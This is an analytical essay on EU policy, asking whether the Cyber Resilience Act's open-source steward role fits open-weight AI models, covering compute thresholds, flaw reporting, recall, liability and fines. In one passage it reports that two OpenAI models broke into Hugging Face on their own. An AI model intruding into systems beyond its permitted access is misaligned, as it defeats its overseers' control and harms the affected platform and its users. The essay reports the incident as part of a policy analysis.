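Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the provider intended this use or failed to take reasonable precautions against it. The ban covers open-source systems too, but recital 12 of the amending regulation says corrective measures must be reasonable given the provider's distribution strategy, "such as open-source releases". Providers that keep control through a platform or web interface may have to track misuse. The CRA likewise ties a steward's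 reporting duties to its involvement.

The amending regulation refers to the CRA only to coordinate the two laws' cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. It does not extend the steward role to AI.

### Supporting a model without having trained it

The AI Act applies to providers, deployers, importers, distributors, certain product manufacturers, authorised representatives and affected persons (Article 2(1), reproduced in Osborne Clarke, 2026). None of these roles fits an organisation that keeps someone else's model available and usable. The Act defines importers and distributors, which might seem close, by reference to AI systems, not models.

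Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to another organisation's repository remains the provider. If several organisations develop a model together, the provider is usually the one that coordinates the work. Someone who modifies an existing model becomes a provider only if the modification is large. The guidelines treat a modification as large if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

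Suppose a start-up releases an open model that took 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and then goes bankrupt. A foundation in Utrecht takes over the download page, answers users' questions and publishes a small update that makes the model harder to misuse. The update takes 10^21 operations, a thousandth of the amount that would make the foundation a provider. The foundation therefore has no duties under the rules for general-purpose models, even if hundreds of companies rely on its work. If it had coordinated the original training, it would have been the provider, would have had to write a copyright policy and could have faced a fine of €15 million.

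The CRA's steward role falls between these two positions. An equivalent in the AI Act could require the Utrecht foundation to have a policy for handling reports of dangerous flaws, without making it responsible for training data it never saw. Such a policy is currently voluntary under the Act, although companies that build the model into high-risk systems will have their own duties.

### Calls for a lighter role

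As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proposal for a CRA-style steward for AI models. Open-source organisations and AI companies have instead asked for exemptions, lighter duties or public support, which is not the same as endorsing a steward role.

The 2023 coalition came closest to proposing something like the steward role, because it wanted duties to reflect what open developers can do. But its two levels of duties depended on how powerful a model was and whether a company deployed it commercially, while a steward's duties depend on an organisation's relationship to the software, regardless of what the software can do. Under the coalition's plan, a volunteer group that trained a small model would still have been the model's provider.

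Hugging Face later sought lighter duties within the existing system. In *EU AI Act: Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft*, it accepted that developers can measure a model's usefulness for cyberattacks, and that collaboration could make this affordable for smaller developers. It argued that open developers could not possibly assess the other listed risks, which were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "harmful manipulation" and "loss of control". The Commission did not fully accept this argument. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists manipulation and loss of human control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

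Other contributions are more general. In *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, Stability AI, which makes image-generation models, proposed amendments to protect open development. The think tank CFG wants Europe to build safety infrastructure, governance standards and defensive capabilities as part of a strategy for open AI. Linux Foundation Europe has concentrated on explaining the law, in a guide by Osborne (2025), *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*.

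Timing may partly explain the lack of proposals. The coalition probably wrote its paper before the steward role existed, and negotiators reached the AI Act deal only nine days after the CRA deal, which left little time to copy the idea. Incentives also differ. Software foundations had reason to welcome a steward's duties in 2023 because they feared being given a manufacturer's duties instead. GitHub and Hugging Face are not the providers of the models their users upload, so a steward role could give them AI Act duties they do not have today.

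## Testing the steward role on open-weight models

There is no published proposal for a model steward, so any list of its duties has to be extrapolated from Article 24 of the CRA. The simplest version keeps each duty and replaces software security with model safety.

| Steward's duty under the CRA | Nearest duty for an open-weight model |
|---|---|
| A cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development | A safety policy on testing before release, documentation and warnings to users |
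| Encouraging developers to handle vulnerabilities | A channel for reports of dangerous flaws, and a procedure for assessing them and publishing corrected versions |
| Reporting exploited vulnerabilities, to the extent of its involvement | Reporting serious accidents or misuse that it learns of, to the same extent |
| Reporting severe incidents on its development systems | Reporting break-ins to the systems that store or distribute the weights |
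| Cooperating with market surveillance authorities | Cooperating with the AI Office and supplying the safety policy on request |

### What the duties could achieve

Parts of such a safety policy already have a counterpart in China. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, calls on model providers and open-source communities to write shared rules, explain the risks of a downloaded model and specify prohibited uses. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes this guidance. Concordia AI, a social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, wrote the framework together. They consider filtering hazardous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. A safety policy would therefore have most of its effect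 before release. Afterwards it could shape the next version and provide guidance to companies that want it, but it would not change the copies that people already have.

The steward's role in handling reported flaws is harder to apply to open-weight models. A software vulnerability is usually a specific defect with a specific repair, whereas many reports about an open-weight model would be about users getting around its safeguards. Users can do this with most such models, so a duty to answer every report would achieve little. Reports of a hidden bias, or of a weakness that lets outsiders hijack applications, would be more useful. Tse and colleagues point out that such flaws spread widely when many applications rely on a few base models, so a single warning could help many companies.

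Sharing information about flaws needs more care with open-weight models than with software, where developers often prepare a patch before they publish the details. Publishing a way around a model's safeguards would help anyone who keeps the old version, even after a better one comes out. The equivalent rule for models would have to allow confidential reports.

The organisation could report only the misuse it can see, which is very little once people run the model on their own computers. Tse and colleagues suggest relying on indirect signals, such as abuse of comparable models that companies run as online services, or monitoring modified versions on public websites. These can reveal types of misuse but will seldom identify a particular user.

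Incidents on an organisation's own systems are much easier to report. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face on their own. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. If Hugging Face had been a steward of models that the intruders could have tampered with, it would have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours.

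The duty to cooperate would matter most for organisations that are not model providers, since the AI Office can already demand information from providers. A supporting organisation could tell the Office which versions exist, remove copies from its own servers and pass on warnings. But the Office would need staff to use this information, and its evaluation unit had 36 just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

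### A consortium, a platform and a company

OpenEuroLLM is a European consortium developing multilingual models designed to comply with EU law. The think tank Centre for Future Generations mentions it in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. The consortium trains its own models, but the CRA's definition of a steward could still cover it by analogy, because recital 19 includes entities that "develop and publish" open-source software among the stewards. However, a steward must be a legal person, and a consortium often isn't one. In that case, the role would probably fall to the member that coordinates the work, which the AI Act would also normally treat as the model provider.

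A public or non-profit developer's present duties depend partly on the size of its model. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10^22 operations, just below the level at which the rules for general-purpose models normally begin. Above that level, the provider must produce a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, neither of which concerns safety. Unless the model poses a systemic risk, these rules do not require the provider to test it for dangers or to answer people who report them. A steward role would therefore add safety duties. It would reduce the developer's burden only if lawmakers also removed the fines or the copyright duties, and without the copyright duties the public would lose information that only the developer has.

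Hugging Face supports models trained by others and hosted more than two million of them by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Santana Gomes, 2026). A steward must ensure the viability of what it supports, and Hugging Face can hardly do that for every model. It would therefore be a steward at most for the few it actively maintains, and its position for the rest would not change.

The CRA spares organisations that merely host software, so a general duty for platforms that host models would need a new rule. This would disappoint anyone who wants platforms to take more responsibility. Tse and colleagues write that hosting platforms are where oversight "actually happens", since researchers and auditors find models and their documentation there. They also expect platforms to take over some identity checks and monitoring from developers. Yet they concede that restrictions on a model's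 use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. The steward role is a better fit for a foundation that adopts an abandoned model, like the one in the Utrecht example. Such a foundation has no duties now and would acquire a few.

Z.AI, for example, gives away highly capable weights and also offers access to the model on its own servers. It released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026, citing the risk of harmful uses. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This account comes from the framework that Z.AI helped write.

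If Z.AI charges for access, then under the CRA analogy it would be like a company that offers paid and free versions of its software. It would have full duties for the service but very few for the weights, even though it can switch off the service and cannot take back the weights. The AI Act is stricter because Z.AI is the provider of the model in both forms. If the model poses a systemic risk, Z.AI must test it and reduce its risks. Replacing those duties with a steward's would remove them from the releases that need them most. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter measures only for open models well below the frontier, and the most intensive evaluation for those that surpass the best closed models.

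### Making a model and supporting one

Many stewards help other people write software, while most model providers train their own models and so look more like manufacturers. This does not legally rule them out as stewards, because under Recital 19 organisations that develop their own free software can be stewards too. The difference is a stronger objection on policy grounds, because an organisation that trains a model chooses the data, runs the tests and decides when to publish. It can therefore do directly what a foundation that relies on volunteers can only encourage.

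The role makes more sense for organisations downstream of the developer. Tse and colleagues divide responsibility among model providers, adapters, hosting services and application developers, following the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. They argue that each group needs its own internal rules because the developer's controls do not come with the weights. A steward role could supply such rules for some adapters and hosts. But the framework leaves open who is responsible when someone modifies a released model to cause harm.

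Santana Gomes divides the problem differently, into hardware controls, software safeguards, institutions and legal liability, and argues that no single layer can deal with every threat. In that scheme, a steward would be one institutional measure among several and would have no power over the computers people use to run a model.

### No recall after release

The Centre for Future Generations warns that applying arguments from open-source software to open-weight models "could undermine the specialised governance these systems require". It was writing about open-source policy in general, but its reasons also apply to the steward role. Nobody can recall weights after release, users can easily remove the safeguards, and thousands of versions without them already circulate.

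The Commission's strongest power is of limited use for open-weight models. In September 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). A provider can stop a service it runs itself, but if it takes down the official download page of an open-weight model, other people will still have copies and can share them.

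As with model weights, nobody can recall every copy of an old software library, and a patch protects only those who install it. The more important difference is that a router company wants to fix a flaw that exposes its customers to attack, whereas someone who has deliberately removed a model's safeguards has no reason to install a safer version. A steward's warnings and updates could therefore help with accidents but would do little against deliberate misuse. The accidents are worth preventing, since companies can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it to their own needs.

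According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the EU's voluntary code of practice for model providers already acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor, and encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to downstream users. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) had criticised a draft of the code because monitoring and protection against theft do not address the risks of weights that are already public.

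Santana Gomes argues that restrictions can also backfire by driving users to informal channels and to providers outside effective oversight. The evidence is indirect and includes chip smuggling and a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. It suggests that people evade restrictions, but not that lighter duties for publishers would make models safer.

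### Misuse without a manufacturer

The CRA can require little of stewards because a manufacturer that builds their software into a product is responsible for the whole product. The AI Act will work similarly when a company builds an open model into a high-risk system. But when a fraudster downloads the same model, there may be no company with a duty to prevent the fraud.

People who modify models and pass them on can also escape regulation, because the Commission's one-third threshold for becoming a provider measures only computing power. Santana Gomes calls this a blind spot, since removing safeguards takes very little computing power. Tse and colleagues describe the underlying test as whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could perhaps apply that test to a small but dangerous modification, but the computing threshold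 gives modifiers a good argument that they are exempt.

Article 22 of the CRA may be more useful here than the steward role. Under it, anyone who substantially modifies a product and makes it available on the market takes on a manufacturer's duties. Those duties cover the affected part, or the whole product if the change affects its overall security. A modification is substantial if it affects compliance with the security requirements or changes the product's intended purpose, however little work it takes. An equivalent rule for models would depend on how dangerous a change is rather than how much computing it takes. It would still not cover anyone who gives away an altered model outside a commercial activity.

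Free software has a similar gap, since criminals can use it without involving a manufacturer. The CRA deals with insecure products and leaves deliberate attacks to other laws, including criminal law. Lawmakers could accept the same division for models that add little to what criminals can already do. The division is much harder to defend for a model that gives criminals a dangerous new ability, because punishment comes only after the harm.

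### Liability for damage

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) offers a second comparison. It sets out who must compensate people for damage, even if no one was at fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought that date forward by one day. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules.

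The directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but it creates no role like the steward. Suppose a foundation gives away an open-source model, and a company builds it into a heating controller that malfunctions and starts a fire. The homeowner can claim compensation from the company but not from the foundation. As in the CRA, responsibility falls on the business that sells the finished product.

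The exemption is less certain for a company such as Z.AI. The directive lacks the CRA's detailed test of monetisation, and it can count products supplied free of charge as part of a commercial activity. A company that gives away weights to attract customers for a paid service could therefore be liable. The legal status of weights is also in some doubt. The directive treats AI systems as products and "mere source code" as information, and a court might have to decide which of these a file of weights resembles.

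A manufacturer can remain liable for defects that arise after release if they come from software within its control or from its failure to supply necessary security updates. But it is not liable for a missing update if it supplied one and the owner did not install it. This is a sensible model for open weights. A publisher could have a duty to warn users and offer a corrected version without being liable for every copy.

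The directive also lets member states compensate victims who have nobody to sue, through existing or new schemes that preferably don't use public revenue. The CRA has nothing comparable for people harmed by software that no manufacturer sells. Compensation under the directive would still leave out many victims of AI misuse, because it covers death, injury and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination.

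### Fines and foreign publishers

The CRA exempts stewards from administrative fines, and Recital 120, in the text published by EUR-Lex, says that member states should not impose other financial penalties on them either. A steward that ignores an order to correct its policy therefore risks little beyond its reputation. That may be acceptable for a software foundation whose users can move to another project, but the risk to reputation is a weak incentive for a company under pressure to release a model before its competitors.

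Fines also have limits, especially against companies abroad. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) cites Clearview AI, which has refused to pay about €100 million in fines from five EU regulators. It argues that the publishers of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are similarly out of reach, because they have no base in Europe and lose no income if Europeans stop downloading free models. This is convincing for a publisher with no European business, but a company that sells access to its models in Europe has revenue to lose.

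The difficulty of collecting fines is a weak argument for stewardship, since a foreign foundation can ignore a corrective order as easily as a fine. The liability directive handles manufacturers outside the EU better, because it also makes their importer or authorised representative liable. A model released as a free download may have neither, but a European company that builds the model into its product is liable as that product's manufacturer.

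De Gregorio suggests a compromise in which developers receive incentives, such as protection from liability, if they follow good practice in testing, transparency and release. Similarly, model stewards could be exempt from fines only if they have a serious safety policy and follow it. This would differ from the CRA, which exempts stewards from fines unconditionally.

### False claims of openness

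A role with lighter duties would give companies another reason to describe restricted models as open. De Gregorio argued that if the AI Act's exemption used a strict definition of openness, one that required developers to release training data, it would exclude most open-weight models, while a loose definition would let risky models avoid scrutiny. The Commission later took a middle course in its guidelines, which are strict about the licence but not about the data.

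Cerqueira Da Costa reports that 97% of Chinese open models have permissive licences but only 12% disclose basic information about their training data, and takes this as a sign of widespread violations. The AI Act's test of openness does not require providers to disclose training data, so the figures do not show that these models fail it. They may show that many providers have yet to publish the required training summary, though providers of older models have until August 2027. Cerqueira Da Costa also objects that providers declare their own status and nobody can check it, but this objection is weaker since the Commission gained the power to inspect models in August 2026.

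A steward role would raise the same problem, because under the CRA an organisation becomes a steward by meeting the definition, without anyone approving it first. The licence is public and easy to check, but it is harder to tell whether a supporting organisation can maintain the model. Open-source software comes with its source code, so a foundation can repair what others wrote. An organisation that has only the weights can adapt a model, but it may be unable to trace a flaw to the training data or retrain the model to remove it. If lawmakers accepted weights alone as the equivalent of source code, some model stewards would be responsible for handling flaws they could not repair.
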